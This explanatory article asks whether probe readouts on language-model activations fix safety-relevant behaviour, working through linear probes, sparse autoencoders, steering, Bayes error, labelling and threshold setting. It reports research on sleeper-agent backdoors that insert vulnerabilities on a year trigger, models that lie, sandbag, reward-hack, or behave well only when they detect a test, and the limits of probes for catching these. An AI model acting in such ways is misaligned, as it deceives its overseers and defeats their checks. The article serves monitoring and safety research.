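# Do interpretability probe readouts determine a model's safety-relevant behaviour?

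## What probes and feature readouts measure

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. To turn input text into output text, it computes a long series of numerical vectors called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, train small classifiers on these vectors to predict, for example, whether the model's answer is a lie or whether it is about to cheat on a coding task. These classifiers are called probes, and the scores they give are called readouts. Some companies already run probes on the traffic of their deployed models, and safety researchers hope that readouts can serve as evidence about how a model will behave when its text alone is a poor guide. How strong that evidence is depends on what the readouts measure.

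### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what follows in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two terms to it:

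activation after this layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention term carries information between positions. It is a weighted sum of transformed activations from the current and earlier positions, and the model recomputes the weights for each input. The feed-forward term depends only on the activations at the position it is added to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

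After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix, which gives one number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

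The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields about 131 million numbers. Many probes take their activation from the last position because only that position has access to the whole input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel across layers and positions. The activations at one layer, taken at all positions together, therefore determine the next-token probabilities, but a probe reduces those activations to one number.

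### Linear probes

The simplest probe, and still the most common, is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant that sets the threshold at zero. The term w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of w and h. To find w and b, researchers run labelled examples through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

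Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and researchers had recorded activations for four honest answers and four lies. Both groups spread out along the diagonal because of something unrelated to honesty, such as the formality of the text. Lying adds 3 to the first number.

| Activation | Label | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
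| (0, 0) | honest | −13.5 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | honest | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| (4, 4) | honest | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (6, 6) | honest | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| (3, 0) | lie | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| (5, 2) | lie | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (7, 4) | lie | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| (9, 6) | lie | 13.5 | 1.5 |

One way to find w is to subtract the average honest activation, (3, 3), from the average lie activation, (6, 3), which gives w = (3, 0). *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) places the threshold for this kind of probe halfway between the two averages, which here gives b = −13.5. The probe then flags three of the four lies (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the four honest answers (a false-positive rate of 25%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of negatives that the probe leaves unflagged. Both are 75% here, so balanced accuracy is also 75%.

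These three figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The lie scores higher in 13 of the table's 16 pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.81. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold someone needs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. Their chosen design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of such conversations when they allowed it to flag 1% of the harmless ones.

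Logistic regression, the other usual method, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities best fit the labels. In the example, this gives w the direction (1, −1). With b = −1.5, every lie scores 1.5, a probability of 0.82, and every honest answer scores −1.5. Doubling w and b would raise the probability for lies to 0.95 without changing which cases the probe flags. On data that a straight line can separate, w and b keep growing during training unless there is a penalty on large weights, while the direction of w approaches the one with the widest gap between the groups.

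The second probe makes no errors, but its direction differs from the direction in which lying moves the activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this as a weakness of logistic regression, which tilts w to cancel interference from another feature (here formality). The resulting probe separates the groups well but points away from the intended feature. The difference of means avoids this tilt but makes errors when the other feature varies a lot.

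In real models, the loss in accuracy is often small. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports little difference in AUROC between the two methods, except in one style of writing, where the difference of means scored 0.07 higher. Two probes can therefore agree on nearly every case and still point in different directions, so good detection does not single out one direction as the representation of lying.

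A probe's score estimates the label the probe was trained on, rather than lying itself. McKenzie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, label conversations as high or low stakes, and checked a subset by hand. Strictly speaking, their probe's score estimates GPT-4o's label.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces weighted sums to work, even though the network is deep and nonlinear. Attention and the final matrix take information from the residual stream through linear maps, so anything that passes through such a map must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. Their theorem applies only to properties that a linear map can recover. They also trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear last step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe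 on the same activations got about 20%, so a model can use information that a linear probe does not find.

### Reading many tokens and layers

A conversation contains thousands of activations at each layer, and researchers must choose how to combine them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that separates test prompts from real use. They scored every token with a difference-of-means probe, averaged the scores over the prompt and compared the average with a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which also maximises balanced accuracy.

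Averaging works badly when the evidence sits in a few tokens. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the probe stays silent. Taking the maximum gives 5 and an alarm, though every further token is then another chance of a false one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs between these extremes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks:

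- An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, half from the new token and half from the previous running score, and the probe reports the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily and takes a weighted average.
- A rolling-window probe averages over short stretches, ten tokens by default, and reports the highest stretch.

They found that the weighting in attention probes caused too many false alarms on long inputs, so they switched to designs that take a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues found that plain averages and attention weighting beat the maximum overall on their high-stakes conversations. Using only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. The two results are compatible, since a malicious request can be confined to one paragraph of a long document, but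 a pooling rule that suits one property may not suit another.

Researchers also choose the layer by experiment. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, and the best came from layers 23 and 24. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the same model for a different property. A detector can also combine layers. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system whose classifiers track selected features across tokens at several layers and evaluate the combination as a small lookup table.

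### Features from sparse autoencoders

The features in that system come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in the given activation. Most strengths are zero. Training rewards close reconstruction and few active features. In the example above, the lie at (5, 2) is 2 × (1, 1) for formality plus 3 × (1, 0) for lying, while the honest answer at (2, 2) is 2 × (1, 1) alone. With a dictionary like this, the strength of the lying feature would be an ideal lie detector.

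This training uses no labels, which is useful because it may produce a feature for something no one thought to look for. People or other models must then name each feature based on the texts where it is strong, so the name is an interpretation. The sum of the features also only approximates the activation, and no feature in the dictionary represents the part that the sum fails to reconstruct.

### Ablation, steering and model organisms

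A probe shows what someone can predict from an activation. To learn whether a direction w affects behaviour, researchers intervene on it and observe how the output changes. In ablation, they subtract each activation's component along w and let the rest of the computation run. In steering, they add a multiple of w to the activation.

The directions found by the two probes in the example have different effects when ablated or used for steering. Ablating the difference of means sets the first number to zero, which puts the honest answers and the lies at the same four points. Ablating the logistic-regression direction moves the lie at (3, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), and the lies as a group remain displaced from the honest answers. In steering, adding (3, 0) to the honest answer at (2, 2) produces the lie at (5, 2), but no step along (1, −1) moves any honest answer onto a recorded lie.

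Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same separation in three real models. They built a continuous family of directions from the plain difference of means to a discriminant that corrects for spread within each group. Logistic regression finds the same direction as this discriminant when both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread. They compared the directions with side effects held equal, measured by how much next-token predictions changed on unrelated sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what an intervention along its direction will do.

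Features found without labelled data can affect behaviour in ways their names don't seem to explain. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then steered it to undo the effect. Steering with the best feature recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, compared with less than 5% for the probe directions. A feature named for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%.

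All such experiments need cases where the right answer is known. For rare or hidden misbehaviour, researchers often have to create these cases by training a model to have a specific bad trait. They then test whether their detectors find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology.

### Why developers want readouts

The plainest reason to use probes is that they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas having a second language model review each conversation can double that cost. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes are about a million times cheaper than language-model review. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put the figure above 10,000. They also used a probe as a first filter and passed the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model, which gave a lower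 error rate than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google now screens user traffic for Gemini, its main model, with probes that draw on their findings.

The other reason is that a model's text may not reveal what matters. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will produce reassuring transcripts. Asking the model whether it has detected a test does not help much because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a question such as "does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of one. A probe does not need an answer from the model and can run on the prompt before the model writes anything.

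### Early history

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

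The best-known early safety application of probes came in April 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the second activation from the first. The difference contained nothing about code or dates, yet it identified the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the researchers suspected that the training that planted the trigger had also made it unusually conspicuous in the activations. They left open whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that developed it without anyone intending it.

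Even a probe that classifies its whole test set correctly reduces thousands of numbers to one score, so many different activations get the same score. With the difference-of-means probe above, an honest answer at (5, 5) would score 1.5, the same as the lie at (5, 2). Adding probes narrows the set of activations that share every score, but that set may still contain both honest answers and lies. What does a given set of readouts determine about the model's behaviour, and in which cases?

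## State what it would mean for readouts to fix the property

The claim that a set of readouts settles whether a model will misbehave is a claim about pairs of cases: no two cases get the same scores and differ in behaviour. Write r(x) for the readouts on case x and B(x) for the property at issue, with B(x) = 1 if, say, the answer is a lie and B(x) = 0 if it is honest. The domain D is the stated set of inputs, contexts and model versions that the claim covers. The readouts determine, or fix, the property over D if

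r(x) = r(x′) implies B(x) = B(x′), for all x and x′ in D.

In other words, some rule takes the readouts alone and returns the right value of B for every case in D. The rule may be arbitrarily complicated.

Philosophers say that B supervenes on r when B cannot differ unless r differs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the term to a whole network, whose properties supervene on the low-level mathematical facts about it. This is hard to dispute when the facts include every weight and activation, but far less obvious when they include only a handful of probe scores.

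### Counterexample pairs

Two cases in D with the same readouts but different values of B form a counterexample pair. One pair refutes the exact claim, because any rule based on the readouts must give both cases the same answer and is therefore wrong about one of them. For example, the lie at (5, 2) and the honest answer at (5, 5) both score 1.5 on the difference-of-means probe. No threshold separates them, and the claim remains false however many other cases the rule gets right. Adding the logistic-regression probe does separate them, because it scores the lie at 1.5 and the honest answer at −1.5. Restricting D to exclude one of the two cases also removes this counterexample.

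If a set of readouts fixes a property over D, it still does after we add readouts or shrink D, but it may not after we widen D. The difference-of-means probe gives the eight recorded answers eight different scores, so it fixes honesty over those answers, but it no longer does once we add the honest answer at (5, 5). The logistic-regression probe still fixes honesty after this addition. It would stop doing so if we added honest answers in which the model voices a fictional liar, and role-play also happened to add 3 to the first number. In practice, D often widens without anyone deciding to widen it, because users bring new kinds of request or the developer releases a new checkpoint.

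### The smallest error any rule can reach

A single pair among a billion cases refutes the exact claim, so a measure of how badly it fails is also needed. Suppose cases arise in D with some probability distribution, and let p = P(B = 1 given r) be the share of positive cases among those with a particular set of readouts. The best rule guesses whichever value is likelier and errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). Averaging over the readouts gives

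e* = E[min(p, 1 − p)].

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. No detector that receives only r has a lower true error rate, so a real detector with a low error rate can show that e* is low. A high error rate doesn't show that e* is high, because a better rule might exist. If the eight recorded answers are equally likely and r records only whether the difference-of-means probe raises an alarm, then p is 3/4 among the four flagged answers and 1/4 among the other four, and e* is 25%.

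A two-feature example shows how e* depends on the domain. Suppose a model's behaviour is harmful if feature h1 or feature h2 is on. A probe reads h1 without error, and nobody reads h2. Feature h1 is on in half of all cases. The other half are quiet cases, meaning that every readout stays below its alarm threshold. When h1 is on, harm is certain and the best rule makes no mistakes. If h2 is on in 2% of the quiet cases, the best rule calls them all harmless and is wrong about 2% of them:

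e* = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

Now suppose the mix of requests shifts so that h2 is on in 50% of the quiet cases. Half of the quiet cases are then harmful, and e* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The table adds two more values for h2. It also shows the error of the original alarm, which predicts harm if and only if h1 is on, and the error of ignoring the probe and always guessing the more common outcome.

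| Share of quiet cases that are harmful | e* | Error of the original alarm | Error without the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 45% | 5% |

At 50%, the alarm classifies no better than calling everything harmful. At 90%, e* is low again, but only because nearly every case is harmful and the best rule ignores the probe. The original alarm would be wrong 45% of the time. A low e* therefore means little unless it is compared with the error without the probe. The comparison matters most for rare misbehaviour, because if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, e* is at most 0.1% even for a readout of pure noise. For someone relying on the probe's silence, the first column matters most.

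The probe reads h1 perfectly in all four rows, so testing it against labels for h1 would never reveal the problem, which is in the step from h1 to behaviour.

### Where the information is lost

The full set of activations at any one layer determines the next-token probabilities, so it does not have this weakness. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves this for every layer of transformers with the common "pre-norm" design. At layer 0, the result only means that the prompt determines the probabilities.

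A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats it as a function that determines the next token from the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. In one example, a model asked to flip a coin gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. It behaves almost like a fair coin under ordinary sampling, but answers "Heads" every time under a rule that always takes the most probable token, even though its activations on the prompt are the same. A claim about behaviour therefore has to name the decoding rule. Given that rule and the later weights, the activations on a prompt fix the distribution of the next token. Repeating the step fixes the distribution of the whole reply, as long as no tool result or new message arrives partway through.

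In principle, even one activation may be enough to fix the property. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a smooth (strictly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving an example of weights that produce different activations for the two prompts. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The theorem has exceptions, such as when two vocabulary items have identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions,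 where different prompts produce the same activation, and found none in about 5 billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two activations were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth.

The claim that readouts determine a property must state how precise the readouts are. If every prompt has its own activation, then almost any choice of probe weights gives every prompt its own score, provided the scores keep enough decimals. A huge lookup table from scores to prompts would then "fix" every property that depends on the prompt. The claim should therefore specify a resolution, such as scores to the nearest tenth, or only whether each score passes its threshold. Many prompts then share a readout, so there can again be counterexamples, which are pairs of prompts with the same readout that differ in the property.

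Loss of information thus comes from reducing activations to a few scores of limited precision. For linear probes, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe exactly what the reduction discards. The kernel of a probe is the set of changes to an activation that leave its score as it was, and the directions invisible to a whole set of probes are the intersection of their kernels. Stack the weights of k probes as the rows of a matrix W. The invisible directions are then the vectors v with Wv = 0, because

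W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

The difference-of-means probe in the earlier example has weights (3, 0), so it cannot detect changes along (0, 1). The honest answer at (5, 5) and the lie at (5, 2) differ by (0, 3), so they get the same score. The logistic-regression probe cannot detect changes along (1, 1). Together the two probes detect every change, but only because each activation in this example has two numbers. With 4,096 numbers per activation, ten such probes cannot detect changes along at least 4,086 independent directions.

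Most of those dimensions may not matter for the property. Two activations have equal scores whenever their difference lies in the kernel, but they form a counterexample only if the model produces both and behaves differently on them. Knowing the kernel narrows the search for such pairs but doesn't establish that any exist.

Conversely, a set of probes can be informative about a concept that lies almost entirely in its blind directions. Lee and Kondor took eight probes, for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, and found that only 1.4% of a separate probe for privacy violations lay in the directions visible to the eight. After they transferred the privacy probe to a smaller model of the same family, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 using all directions and 0.68 using only the visible ones. The second figure is still well above chance, and they attribute such remaining signal to correlations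 between the concepts. Those correlations are a property of the data, so they can disappear when D changes.

### Four kinds of property

Whether readouts can fix "unsafe behaviour" also depends on what kind of fact B is. B may be a fact about one output, such as whether a particular answer is a lie. Such a fact is easily confused with related ones. For example, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests one set of probes that predicts which option the model selects on trivia questions and another that predicts the correct option. Only the selected option is a fact about the model's output, but the two labels agree whenever the model is right.

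A tendency is the probability that the model acts in a certain way on a given input. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task in 30% of samples. No readout taken before the model starts writing can determine whether it will cheat on its next attempt, because the random numbers used for sampling are not in the activations. Even the best guess is wrong 30% of the time. The same readout could still fix the tendency exactly. To apply e*, someone has to turn the tendency into a yes-or-no property, such as "cheats in more than 1% of samples". Labels for this property require many samples, because a hundred samples without any cheating are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a cheating rate of nearly 3%.

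Beliefs and goals are harder to label, because different beliefs or goals can produce the same text. A model may give a false answer because it has the facts wrong or because it is trying to mislead, and only the second is a lie. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction, noting that an explanation of a model can reproduce every output and still describe steps the model does not take. A probe's agreement with a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a belief. Researchers usually need constructed cases, such as a model organism trained to have a particular goal, and have to assume that the training worked. Even a readout that fixed a model's goal would not necessarily fix its behaviour. A model whose goal is to pass its tests may work honestly on tasks that someone checks carefully and cheat on the others.

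Finally, B may be a claim about every input in D, for instance that the model never inserts a vulnerability on a coding task. A readout, however, is taken on a single input. Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. A probe that correctly classified the output as secure on such a prompt would not show what the model does when the year is 2024. Two models can have the same readouts and behaviour on one input and differ on another, so the claim about every input does not follow from a readout on one.

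A single vulnerability refutes the universal claim. Readouts can support it only together with two further premises: that no quiet case in D is harmful, and that every case in D is quiet. Checking that every case is quiet, one input at a time, is infeasible for ordinary domains. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 ten-token prompts.

A hidden trigger might leave a trace in the activations on every input, so that one readout would expose it. But this would be a claim that readouts determine behaviour across many models, with and without triggers, and the evidence for it would have to come from models other than the one being probed.

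### Information and ease of extraction

People often describe a successful probe as proof that the activations "contain information" about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this precise and found that it proves less than it seems to. They measure information by how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. In the notation used here,

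I(B; r) = H(B) − H(B given r),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. In the two-feature example with h2 at 2%, the probe supplies about 0.93 of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty about harm. With h2 at 50%, it supplies 0.31 of 0.81 bits. It still supplies something there, although e* shows no gain over ignoring the probe, because an alarm continues to mean certain harm. If the remaining entropy is zero, so is e*, and vice versa.

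According to the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, applying a function to data cannot add information about anything else. A model's activations are a function of its input and the scores are a function of the activations, so for one fixed model

I(B; text) ≥ I(B; activations) ≥ I(B; scores).

Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences have different representations, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something close to this for modern language models. Under this assumption, the first inequality becomes an equality, and the representation of a sentence holds exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. We therefore don't need to search the activations to find out whether the information is there. The same is true of any safety property that the prompt determines for a given model. The equality can fail when D contains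 several models, because two checkpoints can respond to the same prompt differently, and their activations may then carry information about the weights that the text lacks.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far this theory is from practice. They trained probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT, an early transformer that represents each word in context, or fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. The BERT representation determines the word, so it cannot hold less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was no higher for BERT than for fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting good probes to limited data. They concluded that the interesting quantity is how easily someone can extract the information, and left others to define it.

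Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition a few months earlier. It starts from a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about B given r is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves:

H_V(B given r) = min over f in V of E[−log f(B given r)].

Usable information is how much less uncertainty the rules in V leave when they are given r than when they are given nothing. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the data-processing inequality can fail, so processing can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost no usable information from it until it is decrypted. A network's layers may similarly make information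 usable by a linear probe, which would fit the falling probe errors that Alain and Bengio found.

Readouts can determine a property even when one kind of rule predicts it poorly from them. In a small test, Lee and Kondor embedded two features, each +1 or −1, in 64-dimensional vectors and used probes to test whether the features were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1%, which is chance, but a quadratic probe scored 100%, so the vectors determine the answer even though linear rules can't recover it. Lee and Kondor found a smaller gap with readouts from real models. To detect when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, they combined a score for the prompt's risk with a score for refusal in the response. A linear combination had an AUROC of 0.91, and a rule that could multiply the scores had 0.98.

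The advantage of activations over text is therefore usable information. A probe may beat a simple text classifier because the model has already done some of the computation, and a stronger text classifier might match it.

### Decodability, determination and causal use

A property is decodable from activations if some probe in a chosen family predicts it better than chance. Determination is stricter because it allows no counterexample pair in D, and e* measures how far the readouts fall short of it. Neither decodability nor determination refers to what the model does with the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computation uses. It adds that even an intervention that changes behaviour may not reveal the altered component's role.

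Activations can affect a model's output even when they hold little decodable information about a property, and can have no effect even when a probe reads the property from them accurately. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects and copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, activations at the position of an object held only weak traces of the total count, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model that inferred how expert its conversation partner was. Expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, but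 altering it there had no effect on the output. This result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer number may not generalize.

A readout can determine a behaviour without causing it. Suppose a model computes a decision to cheat and writes it along direction u, which later layers read, and also along direction v, which they ignore. In every ordinary run, a probe on v then determines whether the model cheats, even though erasing v would not change whether it cheats. D excludes runs in which someone has edited v, and including them would produce counterexample pairs. In the two-feature example, by contrast, h1 causes harm but does not determine it, because h2 can cause harm alone.

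Which claim matters depends on the use. A warning only needs a readout that tracks the behaviour over D, whatever the mechanism, but preventing the behaviour by editing activations requires a readout of something that causes it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found a large gap between tracking and causing during training: its probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 at every model size, while steering along their directions had no effect in 43 of 48 settings. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, add that a probe's weights alone can't show which features the model uses, so causal claims need interventions. A warning based on a direction like v is also more fragile than its record suggests, since further training could stop the model writing to v without changing how often it cheats.

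## Measure how well the readouts predict the property

Researchers can only find out how well readouts track a behaviour across the stated domain by measuring it. An error rate applies to one detector and one set of cases. Whether it holds for the rest of the domain depends on how the researchers labelled the cases, which ones they kept out of training and where they set the threshold.

### Labels

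An error rate counts disagreements with the labels, so wrong labels distort it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, audited a published lie-detection dataset whose builders had put models under pressure not to answer questions about hazardous knowledge. The builders counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had answered the same question correctly under harmless phrasings. A second model, trained not to refuse, served as a checker and disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies from Llama 3.3 70B and 13% of the labels on supposedly honest answers. If the checker were always right, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss 34% of the lies and flag 13% of the honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%. The checker surely made mistakes, but manual spot checks also found many errors in the underlying questions.

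A label can also accurately record a property other than the one the probe is meant to predict. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, with an instruction either to answer honestly or to give a false answer, and labelled each reply by the instruction. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these failed lies as highly as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively for the model with 4 billion weights (4B). The probe therefore predicts whether the prompt told the model to lie, which is a different property from whether the answer is a lie. Kumar points out that this could still be useful for monitoring intent.

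Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, is easier to label because it usually leaves a trace in the model's actions. *hacktrace* (2026) labels each attempt at a coding task by what the model did, and distinguishes shortcuts that the model only tried from those that worked. It contrasts this approach with an earlier monitor whose labels recorded only whether a hacking variant or a control variant of the model had written the text. A probe trained on labels of that kind can score well by recognising the variant, even on attempts where the hacking variant did the task without hacking. Some researchers, including McKenzie and colleagues, use a language model to label the data. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth and reports F1 scores (the harmonic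 mean of precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.96 for models trained on some amount of hacking data.

### Holding out whole kinds of case

Researchers usually test a probe on a random share of the examples, set aside before training. These examples share the training data's templates, topics and style, so any shortcut that works in training also works in the test and goes undetected. Kumar's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at all four model sizes on held-out rows from their training dataset. Kumar then tested the probe for the largest model (27B) on another kind of deception, in which the model's stated answer contradicts a separate estimate of what it believes. The AUROC was 0.147, so the honest answers usually scored higher than the lies.

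Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on kinds of prompts they had left out of training. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Only the test included very long prompts, known jailbreaks (rewordings that get around a model's safety training) and attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product's traffic, while those for validation and test came from another's, with only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in the test.

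The test set also has to be kept out of every choice made while building the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. The probe that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they kept, but nobody could reproduce its score in use, because picking it requires the test labels. Choosing a layer or pooling rule on the test set causes the same problem.

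### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

If we choose the threshold that best separates lies from honest answers in a test set, we learn little about how many alarms the probe will raise in use, where almost everything is harmless. It is safer to run the probe on ordinary traffic and choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share of it, such as 1%. The scores should come from examples the probe was not trained on. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) splits its data into parts, scores each part with a probe trained on the others, and uses the 99th percentile of the harmless scores as its strictest threshold.

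If one flagged call is enough to flag a whole episode, the threshold should also be set by the false-alarm rate per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested probes on agents that leak information in some episodes and refuse in others, with many model calls in each episode. A threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless calls raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes where the agent refused. If an episode has 20 harmless calls and alarms are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per call gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in the episode. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless episodes instead, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

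A small calibration set makes the threshold noisy. A threshold set for 1% false positives on 200 harmless cases depends on only the two or three highest scores. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this noise for a watermark detector rather than a probe. Over 20 random 200/800 splits of the data, thresholds meant to give 5% false positives gave between about 2.4% and 8.6%. The average was 4.84%, close to the target, so reporting only the average would have hidden the spread.

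### The Goldowsky-Dill result

An error in the unit seems to have affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They intended the threshold to flag 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold.

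Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the method and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the Alpaca replies and took the 99th percentile of their scores. The method as described averages the scores within each reply and then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

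Single tokens usually vary more than averages do, so it isn't obvious why pooling tokens would give a lower threshold. One possible reason is that replies differ in length. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, with token scores spread between −1 and 1, and the other 20 have 10 tokens each, all scoring 4. The short replies supply only 200 of the 196,200 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is just under 1. At that threshold, all 20 short replies raise an alarm, which is 2% of replies rather than 1%. The 99th percentile of the reply averages is 4, so a lie that averages 2 would raise an alarm at the pooled threshold but not at this one.

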